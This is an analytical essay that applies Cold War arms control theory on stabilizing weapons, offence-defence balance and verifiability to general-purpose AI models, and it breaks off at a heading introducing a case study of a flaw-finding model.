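# Why General-Purpose AI Resists Being Sorted into Stabilizing and Destabilizing Capabilities

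## What makes a weapon stabilizing, and what a general-purpose model is

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals feel no pressure to strike first in a crisis or to build more arms in peacetime. The idea took shape in the late 1950s, as American strategists looked for ways to make a surprise nuclear attack less tempting to both sides. Arms control theorists call a weapon stabilizing if it reduces either kind of pressure and destabilizing if it increases either. Their standard example of a stabilizing weapon is the missile submarine, which can hide at sea and retaliate after an attack. The usual destabilizing example is a land-based missile with many warheads in a silo whose position the enemy knows.

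It is an open question whether the same sorting works for artificial intelligence. The hard case is the general-purpose model, an AI model trained broadly enough to do many different tasks, both civilian and military. A single model can translate a manual, find flaws in software and summarize intelligence reports. Its developers often learn what it can do only after building it.

Negotiators still have good reasons to want a list of stabilizing and destabilizing AI capabilities. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the purpose of nuclear arms control as removing or limiting the items that create instability on both sides. Negotiators therefore need to know which items those are. This need is greater for AI than it was for missiles because no large economy is likely to give up general-purpose models. With a list,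 governments could ban a few frightening capabilities and leave the rest to hospitals, banks and programmers. They would also need less trust in each other, since a ban on a capability applies regardless of its owner's intentions.

### Pressure to strike and pressure to build

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of surprise attack, and he and Morton Halperin built a programme for arms control on it in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They began from the claim that enemies have military interests in common, because both can lose a war that neither wanted. They worried most that the weapons of their day might give an "enormous advantage" to whichever side started a war. If both sides believe in that advantage, even a peaceful state may attack because it expects to be attacked. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A crisis is stable when neither side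 has that reason to attack. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, quotes the passage on the "enormous advantage" and treats crisis stability as the early theorists' central contribution.

Simple arithmetic shows how weapons affect a state's decision to strike first. Suppose the state expects a loss *F* if it strikes first and a larger loss *S* if the enemy does, and counts continued peace as no loss. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p*, its expected loss is *p* × *S* if it waits and *F* if it strikes. Striking looks better once *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. If a first strike would spare the state little (*F* = 80, *S* = 100), it will hold back until it is 80 percent sure that an attack is coming. If a first strike would spare it most of the damage (*F* = 20), a 20 percent suspicion is enough. Each side can work this out for the other, which pushes both estimates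 of *p* upwards. Jervis names the same two variables, the advantage of striking first and the perceived likelihood of war, and points out that the early theorists neglected a third, how good a state expects continued peace to be. If the state expects a loss of 10 from peace, the threshold in the second case drops from 20 percent to about 11.

Arms-race stability, the peacetime counterpart of crisis stability, exists when neither side feels driven to enlarge or improve its forces by fear that the other could gain from striking first. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, treats the two as the same phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears for its missiles can fire them within minutes, disperse them within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. Nikita Khrushchev chose to move existing weapons when he sent missiles to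 Cuba in 1962. Acton thinks he did so partly because he had learned early that year that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

Acton also warns against judging stability by hardware alone. The hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles determine what he calls first-strike stability. Crisis stability requires first-strike stability, but panic, bad advice and misperception can still undermine it. Cold War analysts concentrated on hardware partly because they could quantify it.

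Some strategists have doubted that stability in this sense deserves so much attention. Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter objected in 1988 that a mistaken fear of attack is not the main reason countries go to war. Acton replies that nobody said it was, and that the theory concerns one path to nuclear war, which is worth closing whatever the others are. Colin Gray raised a more serious objection. The United States had promised to protect Western Europe, and its threat to use nuclear weapons first in doing so seems empty if a first strike can achieve nothing. Gray concluded that the United States could not accept that much crisis stability. Jervis answers that limited wars can slip out of anyone's control, and that this risk deters an attack on allies even when both arsenals are safe. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling himself was developing policies for nuclear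 coercion in the same years as his work on stability, and wrote a memo on nuclear strategy that President Kennedy read at the height of the Berlin crisis. A government can therefore want a weapon even if it agrees that the weapon is destabilizing.

### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Theorists of stability ask how weapons affect a crisis between two nuclear powers. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked more generally when one state can make itself safer without making its neighbours less safe. Usually it cannot, which is the security dilemma of his title. He argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether anyone can tell the two apart.

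The offence-defence balance has two parts. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If 50 cents is enough, an extra $100 million on one side leads to $50 million in reply, then $25 million in return, and the race ends at about $200 million in all. If the offset costs $1.50, the replies grow to $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, and continue until one side runs out of resources. (The figures are illustrative; the reasoning is Jervis's.) The second part is whether it is better to attack or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. Jervis links the cost ratio mainly to arms races and the advantage of moving first to stability in a crisis.

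Distinguishability is how easily a rival can tell one kind of use from another, which for Jervis means offensive from defensive. Where it is high, he expects peaceful states to recognize each other by the weapons they buy, and to get early warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive ones. They can also sign an obvious treaty, a ban on weapons useful for attack, which is the original form of the negotiator's list.

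Jervis was cautious about how often such a list is possible. Forts are about as defensive as a weapon can be. Anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack, even though they can only hit enemy planes that come within range. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its advance. Jervis settled for asking whether a weapon is more useful for attacking or defending in a given setting. The setting can even reverse the labels. When nuclear powers deter each other by threatening each other's cities, defending one's own cities counts as offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack.

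### A classification that worked

The method works best for missiles with several warheads. In a simple example with round numbers, two rivals each have 100 missiles, each in its own silo. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying it. If the two chances are independent, the silo survives both warheads with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the pair destroys it with probability 0.96.

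| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles fired | 100 | 20 |
| Silos attacked | 50 | 100 |
| Silos destroyed, on average | 48 | 96 |
| Attacker's missiles left | 0 | 80 |
| Victim's missiles left | 52 | 4 |

With one warhead per missile, the attacker fires all its missiles and the victim still has 52. The attacker could destroy more missiles, 80 in total, by aiming a single warhead at every silo, but it would still have none left against the victim's 20. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker fires a fifth of its missiles and keeps 800 warheads against the victim's 40.

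The two governments are the same in both columns and may be equally peaceful in each. But in the right-hand column the side that waits risks losing nearly everything, and each side knows that the other can see this. In the terms used above, *F* has fallen far below *S*, so a faint suspicion becomes a reason to fire. The peacetime arithmetic is just as bad, because one new ten-warhead missile can destroy 4.8 silos on average. A defender who tried to stay safe by digging more silos would need about five for every missile the rival added. Arms controllers called the multiple-warhead silo missile destabilizing for these reasons. The problem was that its warheads could be aimed separately. Jervis reports that many analysts opposed it but favoured an older design whose several warheads could not be aimed at separate targets. The older design helped a retaliatory strike get past a city's defences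 and did little to threaten silos.

The United States and Russia wrote this reasoning into the START II treaty, signed on January 3, 1993. President George H. W. Bush's message to the Senate, printed in the U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), described land-based missiles with independently targetable warheads as the most destabilizing type of nuclear weapon, and America's sea-based force as stabilizing. The treaty's limits reflected this distinction. By 2003, it would have allowed each side at most 3,500 deployed strategic warheads, with up to 1,750 on submarine missiles and none on multiple-warhead missiles in silos. Russia would have had to destroy every SS-18, its heaviest missile. It could have reused 90 of the silos for a smaller single-warhead missile, but only after pouring five metres of concrete into the bottom of each and fitting a ring near the top too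 narrow for an SS-18.

The treaty never entered into force. *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II* records that Russia withdrew on June 14, 2002, on the ground that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had expired. But the classification remained in use. In its 2010 review of nuclear policy, which Acton quotes, the Obama administration argued for a single warhead on each American silo missile because this would give both sides less reason to strike first.

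START II treated submarines differently. The United States could keep 18 Trident submarines and meet the limit by cutting the load on each missile from eight warheads to four, so the missiles could still carry multiple warheads. These missiles were different because a submarine on patrol has no fixed position, so an attacker has nowhere to aim two warheads and the calculation does not apply. Jervis puts more weight on the point that submarine missiles are poorly suited to attacking other submarines. One side can add to its fleet without endangering the other's, so the other has no military need to respond. In 1978 he thought submarine missiles were probably also too inaccurate to hit many military targets, though he cited a study that suggested otherwise.

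All of this depends on the submarines being at sea and staying hidden, which AI-assisted detection may make harder. A submarine in port is as easy a target as a silo, and probably easier. So even in arms control's best example, stability depended only partly on the properties of the weapon. It also depended on posture, meaning how a state deploys, readies and authorizes its forces.

### Four conditions for sorting

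Negotiators had much less success sorting tanks at Geneva in 1932 and anti-satellite weapons decades later. The missile met four conditions that made it easier to sort. These conditions are generalizations from the START II case, and no treaty or theorist lists them in this form.

1. Negotiators can separate the item from other items, so that a limit on it leaves the rest alone.
2. The item's effect on stability follows from its properties in a setting that both sides know.
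3. Its owner knows those properties before fielding it.
4. A rival can observe whether the owner has it.

Nuclear missiles were easy to sort into stabilizing and destabilizing types because they have almost no use except as weapons. The main civilian use was launching satellites, which START II addressed by letting the United States keep its Peacekeeper missile as a space rocket. Simple arithmetic could settle much of the question because there were only two rivals, with fixed silos in known places.

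Flight tests met the third condition and much of the fourth. No government would trust its survival to a missile it had never flown, and the other side could watch the flights. Under the first START treaty, as published in the State Department's *START Treaty*, a new type of missile therefore counts as carrying the largest number of warheads with which its owner has flight-tested it.

The negotiators made hard-to-see items visible. START II let each side move up to 100 heavy bombers to conventional missions, but if others of the same type stayed nuclear, the converted bombers had to differ in a way that satellites or other remote sensors could detect. Fujimoto and Benz describe a harder problem under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia had two missiles that looked identical, the SS-20 and the SS-25, and the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring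 the neutrons their warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz stress that experts from either country could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. They find no equivalent for AI, where attempts to interpret a model's internal workings have not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

### What a general-purpose model is

Lonergan (2025) writes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that "AI is not a military capability in itself." Following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, she compares it to electricity, which other technologies run on. Armed forces can use AI to sift intelligence, advise commanders, guide drones, and attack or defend computer networks. Lonergan expects each of these uses to raise its own problems for deterrence, so she gives no overall verdict on "military AI."

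The breadth comes from how developers make the models. Older programs ran on if-then rules that people wrote by hand. In machine learning, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains, the program finds patterns in data instead. For a language model, the data is mostly text. Developers start with billions of numbers, called weights, set at random. They have the model predict the next fragment of a passage, compare the prediction with the real text, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. They repeat this over trillions of fragments and usually add rounds in which the model practises tasks and receives scores. This process is called training. Engineers measure its size by training compute, the total number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

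A general-purpose model that learns to predict text about chemistry, contract law and computer code picks up some skill in all three, without its developers adding each ability separately. They have to test the model to find out how much skill it has in each. The trained model is a file of weights, so anyone who copies the file has copied the model.

Several things can then change what the model does in practice:

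- Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on narrower material. It alters the weights, and can sharpen a skill or remove a reluctance to use one. Anyone who holds the weights can do it.
- A harness is the software around the model in a test or a product. It supplies tools, memory and instructions, so that a model which could otherwise only write about a program can run it, read the error message and try again.
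- Safeguards limit what users can get out of the model. They include training it to refuse certain requests, filters that screen questions and answers, and rules about who has access.
- Inference compute is the calculation that a trained model uses when it runs. A user who pays for more of it can let the model work longer on a problem or set many copies to work at once, and often gets a better answer from the same weights.

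So the question of what the model can do has no single answer. A capability is a kind of task that a model can do under stated conditions, and the conditions matter as much as the task. A system is the model together with its harness, safeguards and users. A use is the task someone uses the system for, and posture means the same for AI systems as it does for missiles. The table compares these terms with the missile case.

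| | Multiple-warhead missile | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | A missile and its ten warheads | A file of weights |
| Capability | Destroying a silo with a known probability | Finding flaws in software, under stated conditions |
| System | Missile, launcher, crew and command links | Model, harness, safeguards and users |
| Use | A first strike, or retaliation | A bank repairing its own code, or a spy agency breaking into a rival's network |
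| Posture | On alert in a silo | Standing orders to enter a rival's command network in a crisis |

The missile's rows are closely linked. Anyone who knew its capability and where it was based could work out what it was good for, and a treaty that removed the missile removed everything below it in the column. The model's rows are much less closely linked. The bank and the spy agency may be running the same weights, so taking the capability from one takes it from both. Anyone who wants to call something in the right-hand column stabilizing or destabilizing must therefore first choose what to judge: a capability, a use, a posture or, as some regulators prefer, an amount of compute.

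Lonergan thinks a state will find it very hard to deter a rival from developing a future AI capability, partly because neither state can say in advance what the capability would look like or when its development would cross the line. Deterring a specific use in a specific situation seems more feasible to her, though the opacity of AI systems would make violations hard to define.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a capability's effect also depends on a state's nuclear posture. One example is software that recognizes the signs of a missile launch in sensor data. A state that trusts its second-strike force, the weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate, can wait for officers to check the software's warning before acting on it. A state that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first minutes has a motive to skip that check. The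 article concedes that there is still little evidence on how militaries will bring AI into their nuclear forces. If its argument holds, though, the same software would make one country modestly safer and another more likely to launch on a false alarm, and testing the model would not show which effect to expect.

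## Sorting weapons at Geneva in 1932 and in the anti-satellite talks

Governments tried to sort weapons by type sixty years before START II. In February 1932 the World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva under the League of Nations to negotiate a general treaty limiting land, sea and air forces. In April the delegates adopted a principle they called qualitative disarmament, which meant selecting certain types of weapon and either banning them for every state or placing them under international control.

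The League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932) prints a resolution of April 22 that asked technical commissions for land, sea and air to select the weapons that were "most specifically offensive", "most efficacious against national defence" or "most threatening to civilians". The land and naval commissions reported by early June, but neither could agree on a list.

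### What the experts agreed on

The land commission's experts had little trouble working out which guns could destroy which forts. Destroying the strongest forts, with about two metres of concrete, took a gun of more than 320 mm calibre firing a shell of more than 500 kg. Destroying forts with about one metre of concrete took a gun of about 250 mm and a 200 kg shell. The commission agreed unanimously that mobile guns of these two classes most threatened national defence.

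The delegations agreed about the largest guns but not about those below 250 mm. One group put the limit at about 100 mm, another at 155 mm and a third at 220 mm. Some delegations thought that guns in this range did more to protect a country than to threaten it. The commission noted that armies most commonly used a calibre of about 150 mm, so the dispute covered the guns in ordinary use.

Applying the test about civilians depended on the depth of a battlefield, which the delegations disputed. Germany, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria, Italy and the Soviet Union said that the troops in a battle occupied a zone 15 to 20 km deep on each side. Eighteen other delegations, including Britain, France and the United States, said that important targets could lie up to 50 km back, because reserves with motor transport could reach the front from there in five or six hours. A gun with a range of 40 km mainly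 endangers civilians on the first view and soldiers on the second. Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria had lost the First World War, and the peace treaties already restricted their heavy weapons.

The experts found tanks harder to classify and could find no precise technical line between a tank and an armoured car. Some delegations thought the difference lay more in use than in construction, which meant a government could always use a permitted vehicle for a forbidden purpose. One large group wanted to classify every tank as offensive because tanks help an attacker achieve surprise. Another large group drew the line at roughly 20 to 25 tons and defended lighter tanks as useful for scouting or, in some countries, police work. France argued that only a tank of at least 70 tons, and more likely 100, could assault permanent fortifications.

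Some delegations at Geneva thought it pointless to ban light tanks when a factory could turn farm or commercial vehicles into something similar. Others feared that a ban would favour countries with strong metal industries, which could design civilian vehicles for later conversion. Poland wanted any limit on tanks to come with measures against converting tractors and against making tanks in tractor factories. Sceptics replied that a converted tractor would always fight worse than a real tank. They were probably right about tractors, but the same concern later arose about spacecraft, where it was more serious.

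### How the answers followed the interests

The naval commission began by conceding that nearly all naval weapons were both offensive and defensive. It thought it "very difficult, if not impossible" to separate the two on technical grounds, since a weapon's character varied with each country's circumstances. So it asked a narrower question. If a state chose armed aggression or went on the offensive, which weapons would bring it quick success? The table gives the answers of six powers on whether each type of ship was specifically offensive. (Capital ships were the largest gun-armed warships, mainly battleships.)

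| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Yes |
| Britain | No | Depends on the aircraft carried | No, but most threatening to civilians |
| Japan | No | Yes | No |
| France | Above a certain size | No, leaving bombers aside | No |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Only if capital ships disappear |
| Germany | Above the limits in the Versailles Treaty | Yes | Yes, citing the Versailles Treaty |

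Only the three powers with the largest battle fleets held that battleships were not offensive, calling them the backbone of defence for countries with long coasts and vital sea routes. Italy said it had such coasts and routes too, but concluded that battleships were offensive. Japan called the submarine indispensable to a power with an inferior navy. France and several smaller states called it the best defence of small and medium navies, and warned that abolishing it would widen the gap between weak and strong.

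The Versailles Treaty of 1919 had disarmed Germany, and German delegates told the naval commission that the treaty had already settled which weapons were offensive, because it was meant to make German aggression impossible. Extending its bans to every country would not have taken away any weapon Germany could lawfully own. The line Germany proposed for capital ships, 10,000 tons and 11-inch guns, also spared its new "pocket battleship". Time reported that the French delegate Charles Dumont called that ship "definitely offensive", and that Baron von Rheinbaben of Germany answered by bringing up the big ships that had blockaded German ports in the war.

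Aircraft divided the conference in the same way. Most powers wanted to abolish both bombers and bombing, according to the historian Dick Richardson, cited in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies, 2004). Britain held out for an exemption for "police bombing", meaning bombing to keep order in territories it ruled.

The Soviet delegation complained that the experts were only expressing their governments' wishes, and insisted that the technical facts allowed a definite, numerical answer. It had a point about the experts, but self-interest does not explain every position in the table. Italy and China argued that submarines were defensive as long as other navies had battleships, and that building them would become offensive if battleships disappeared. This position is sensible, but no ban on a single item can accommodate it. France added that every battleship, carrier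 and submarine was offensive in the hands of an aggressor, so classifying a ship required judging the government that owned it.

The submarine's later history supports the Italian and Chinese point. In 1932 the United States called it the naval weapon best suited to secret preparation and sudden attack. By 1993 an American president was describing a submarine force as stabilizing. Submarines now carried nuclear missiles, but the setting had also changed, in that their stealth now protected a retaliatory force.

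### Why the conference failed

*Disarmament*, a British Official Wireless news bulletin of May 28, described the naval report as inconclusive. On June 22 President Herbert Hoover tried to bypass the experts with a plan to cut arms by a third and abolish tanks, bombers, heavy guns, and chemical and biological weapons. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union accepted it. Davies notes that the plan would have left the American army almost untouched, because the reduction applied only to troops beyond those needed for internal order. France objected that it offered no security against Germany. Britain's foreign secretary rejected nearly all of it on July 7. The German delegation walked out on July 23 because the other delegations would not recognize Germany's equal rights.

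Britain presented a complete draft treaty in March 1933, after Germany had returned to the conference and Hitler had become chancellor. The draft limited mobile guns to four inches (about 100 mm) and tanks to sixteen tons, and it banned bombing except for "policing". Germany left for good on October 14, and the conference adjourned for the last time on June 11, 1934.

On this account, the conflict between France's demand for security and Germany's demand for equality would probably have made the conference fail whatever the experts had found. Its collapse is therefore weak evidence that weapons cannot be sorted. The British draft shows that a government could write down limits without first settling which weapons were offensive. The commissions' reports are better evidence, because their members agreed on what a shell does to concrete but disagreed on what to conclude from it, each having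 a different frontier and enemy in mind. The analysts who classified silo missiles, by contrast, had only two rivals to consider and one question to answer, which was whether striking first would give a side an advantage.

Scholars later found a similar problem in offence-defence theory. The political scientist Jack Levy objected in 1984 that writers had defined the offence-defence balance in several incompatible ways, including the ease of taking territory and the incentive to strike first. In summary, Hickey (2024) writes in *The GPT Dilemma*, critics fault the approach for vague claims, hard-to-measure variables and doubtful predictions.

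In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defended the concept of an offence-defence balance by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. Suppose a defender has spent $10 billion and an attacker would need to spend $25 billion to break through. The ratio is 2.5, and defence has the advantage. Analysts can estimate the ratio for a particular pair of states by working through the likely campaign. This definition meets much of Levy's objection, but it offers little help to anyone drafting a list of banned weapons. The ratio depends on geography and the size of both armies as well as technology, so it can't be calculated for a type of weapon, such as the tank, on its own.

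### The Space Shuttle as a suspected weapon

No one at Geneva disputed that a battleship was a weapon, but when the United States and the Soviet Union began discussing a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, they could not agree on which objects were weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces these talks through declassified American records.

Space had been easier to police at first. Early satellites did few things, and military ones looked and behaved differently from scientific ones. A 1966 American report concluded that the Soviet Union would find it "extremely difficult" to hide bombs in orbit. The following year the two countries signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections.

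During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union moved towards space stations and craft that could manoeuvre close to other objects. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Both countries' armed forces also came to use satellites for navigation, surveillance and targeting, and satellites then spread to civilian work such as shipping and surveying.

The Carter administration sought a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978. Its officials recognized that verification would be extremely hard because many systems built for other purposes could serve as weapons. The Soviets repeatedly asked to add the Space Shuttle to the list of banned systems. The Americans considered the Shuttle a civilian vehicle and said they would not use it against satellites, but they could not devise a way for the Soviets to check this. The United States also worried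 that Soviet satellites might carry hidden weapons. The talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which historians often blame for ending them.

When the Soviet Union made new proposals in the early 1980s, Secretary of State George Shultz rejected them over verification. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban because anti-satellite capabilities were "inherent in some systems developed for other missions". Inspections might help in principle, but the administration would not risk exposing information about American forces and civilian space activities. A third round of talks, from 1987 to 1989, failed over the same difficulty.

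The Reagan administration may have found a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable because it did not want one, since it was pursuing space defences of its own. That explanation fits the Carter administration less well, because Carter's officials wanted the ban and reported the same obstacle. Hostility between the superpowers cannot easily explain the lack of a satellite agreement either, since both administrations signed missile agreements in these years, SALT II in 1979 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

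### How much to monitor, and what monitoring gives away

Vaynman and Volpe think two properties of the technology explain the difference. They start from a trade-off in every arms control agreement, which must give each side enough information to catch cheating but not so much that it exposes other weaknesses.

Distinguishability determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Jervis applied the word to offence and defence, while Vaynman and Volpe apply it to military and civilian uses. They consider a technology's physical features, how its military and civilian versions develop, how states deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert one version into the other. A rival can learn a lot about a warship from outside the shipyard, because it has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a rival needs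 someone inside the plant to tell which it is doing.

Inspections reveal more when a technology is highly integrated, meaning widely used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Integration tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. An inspector checking armed drones may learn about the weak points of other drones, what is in the next hangar, and how many drones the country could build in a war. A visit to a civilian drone factory could also reveal trade secrets. Nuclear plants are more isolated, so a visitor learns little there about tanks or aircraft.

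The two properties make four combinations. To test them, Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the Industrial Revolution. The table has 29 entries because five technologies changed category over time.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Technologies | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Rockets since 1970; space technology, 1957–70 | Best prospects for agreement |
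| Hard to tell apart | Low | Nuclear and chemical technology; hypersonic vehicles; biotechnology, 1915–53; rockets, 1944–70; firearms before 1840 | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Air defence; fixed-wing aircraft; helicopters; airships; armoured vehicles; artillery; explosives; cruise missiles; early drones; modern firearms; lasers; machine guns; ships; railcars; submarines; torpedoes | Agreement possible with limited or no inspections |
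| Hard to tell apart | High | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; motor vehicles; biotechnology since 1953; space technology since 1970 | "Dead zone" |

Rockets show that a technology can change category. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union launched satellites and warheads with the same boosters from the same sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads, while military missiles sat in hardened silos. American intelligence could tell them apart without visiting the sites, and the SALT negotiators stopped asking for inspections. The change came partly from engineering and partly from each side's decisions about where to base its missiles.

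Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is isolated from the rest of a country's defences. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspectors inside their civilian nuclear plants. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no concern about the rest of their defences. Warships are easy to tell apart from civilian ships but are closely tied to the rest of a country's defences. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of the great fleets without inspections, because intelligence services could follow the construction of a battleship.

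In the dead zone, an agreement needs close inspection, but states see it as too great a security risk. The anti-satellite talks fell in this zone. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, and they consider it badly flawed because states cannot verify it.

The theory fits the record well, but the categories that matter most contain few cases, with two in the best category and five in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe coded the cases themselves, and they admit that in several, including hypersonic vehicles and torpedoes, other causes make the effect of technology hard to isolate.

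In their table, nearly everything the land and naval commissions argued about at Geneva, including tanks, artillery, battleships and submarines, falls in the category where limited agreements are possible. States did reach such agreements. The naval treaties capped ships, and a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe capped armoured vehicles and combat aircraft. These agreements mostly counted weapons without having to decide which were offensive. The delegates of 1932 could recognize a tank but could not agree on whether it was offensive. The anti-satellite negotiators of 1978 had a different problem, because they could not agree on whether the Space Shuttle belonged in the talks. A general-purpose AI model raises both the question of whether it is offensive and the question of whether it belongs in the talks.

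### Why AI lands in the dead zone

AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out anything that is neither a weapon nor a platform for one, including components such as semiconductors and enabling technologies such as electricity. They briefly coded a dozen of the excluded technologies, and rated semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They kept such items out of the test partly because including them would have biased it in the theory's favor. Nobody had seriously tried to ban electricity, for example, so the lack of a treaty on it is weak evidence about verification.

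Their verdict on AI, given in their conclusion, is therefore an extrapolation. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI from the outside, with any sign of its purpose found only in the code, so an inspector would need access to the system's inner workings. But AI is likely to spread through many weapons and industries, and a government would fear that even a limited look at its algorithms could reveal something about all those weapons and industries. They call the resulting obstacles to controlling AI insurmountable, and expect them to remain even after states understand the technology better.

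They suggest that governments manage behaviour instead of capabilities. A state would watch what its rivals do with AI and would not need to know what they have built. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the state can respond only after the damage is done. A rule against dazzling satellites, for example, would give no warning that a rival could do it. Whether this is tolerable depends on the damage. A state can recover from losing a few satellites, but a rule about behaviour would be of little use if the first violation could disable the state's ability to retaliate.

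### Rating each stage separately

Hickey accepts the two properties but doubts that a single rating adequately describes AI. He argues that integration matters mostly once a model is in use, while distinguishability varies between stages of development, so he rates each stage separately.

| Stage | Part | How easily a rival can tell civilian from military |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data | Low |
| | Algorithms | Very low |
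| | Computing power | Low to medium |
| Capabilities | General ability and specialist knowledge | Falls as models improve |
| System | Software | Medium |
| | Hardware | High |
| Deployment | Specialization | Rises as civilian and military versions diverge |

Algorithms tell a rival the least because developers keep the details secret and the file of weights is small enough to move without much risk of detection. Data is slightly more revealing. Initial training text is too broad to show much, but a collection of labelled satellite images of missile launchers, used for fine-tuning, would reveal a good deal about its owner's plans. Computing power leaves physical traces, but a rival who finds a large cluster of chips still has to work out what it is for.

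For general-purpose models, the capability ratings matter most. Hickey thinks that as models become more general, sorting their abilities into military and civilian becomes very difficult in principle. Long-term planning helps both an army general and a logistics company. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could also help sort the wounded on a battlefield.

Hickey illustrates the loss with Aegis, an American missile defence system whose software and interceptors could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against longer-range ones. He says Vladimir Putin supported an American deployment of Aegis in the Black Sea in 2009 because it posed little threat to Russia's missiles and was plainly meant for Iran's. The system's narrowness made the American intention believable. A more general model that could track medium-range missiles might learn to track longer-range ones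 too, so the same deployment would reassure Russia less.

But the interceptors would still have a limited range, and changing them would take new hardware and new tests that a rival could watch. This is why Hickey rates military hardware as highly distinguishable. He concludes that limits on weapon platforms are more workable than limits on AI models. States could, for example, cap the number of armed drones without restricting the models.

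Hickey also has a partial answer to the problem of secrets. He proposes a Digital Treaty on Open Skies, named after the treaty that let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory. Under it, states could test each other's models by giving them tasks and recording the results. These tests measure what a model does without revealing how its developers built it. Anyone can already run them on a publicly available model, but Hickey concedes that governments may be reluctant to share results that reveal a military model's strengths and weaknesses.

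These points weaken Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion for some uses of AI, because if a use needs a distinctive weapon, states can try to limit that weapon. They do little to weaken it for the model itself. Hickey rates the algorithm lowest and expects capabilities to become harder to distinguish as models improve. He also admits that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon runs, because its owner can easily change the software. His ratings are judgments rather than measurements. The paper gives his affiliation as OpenAI, whose products would escape the limits he prefers. This doesn't invalidate his argument, but it is relevant because states at Geneva favored definitions that spared their own weapons.

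Some of the ratings will also change over time. Hickey describes a conversion rate between civilian and military progress. If a 10 percent improvement in civilian performance brings a 1 percent improvement in military performance, the rate is 0.1 and the two uses are still fairly separate. If it brings 9 or 10 percent, a rival has to treat every civilian advance as a military one. In 2024 he thought the rate was low, mainly because models were too unreliable for many military settings and expensive to adapt to them. He expected it to rise as those problems eased.

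Hickey's other main claim is that a state must settle whether a technology is in civilian or military use before it can ask whether that use is offensive or defensive. The second question often makes no sense at the early stages of development, because a warehouse full of chips or a collection of text is neither offensive nor defensive. The first question applies at every stage, from the chips to the finished system, and he thinks states can answer it more easily.

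The anti-satellite talks support his view of which question comes first, since the two sides could hardly discuss what the Shuttle would do in a war while they disagreed on whether it was a military vehicle. But Geneva shows that answering the first question may settle little. Every delegation knew that a submarine was military, and they still gave four or five different answers about what it was for. Establishing that a model is in military use would likewise leave its owner's rivals to work out what it is for, the question that divided the delegates in 1932.

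Limiting platforms works for missiles and drones because an AI model needs a machine that a rival can see and count, but breaking into a computer network needs no such machine. Hickey notes that the victim of a cyber operation may be unable to identify the attacker or the motive until afterwards, and that an intruder who enters a network for defensive reasons can later use the same access to attack.

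## Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws that serve attack and defence

Limits on weapon platforms cannot cover network intrusion, so a negotiator worried about AI-assisted break-ins would have to judge the skill itself. "Finding flaws in software" seems a fair candidate for a list because it is quite specific and measurable. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American AI company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, provides a test case. It was a general-purpose language model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that Anthropic did not plan to release it to the public.

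### What the model found

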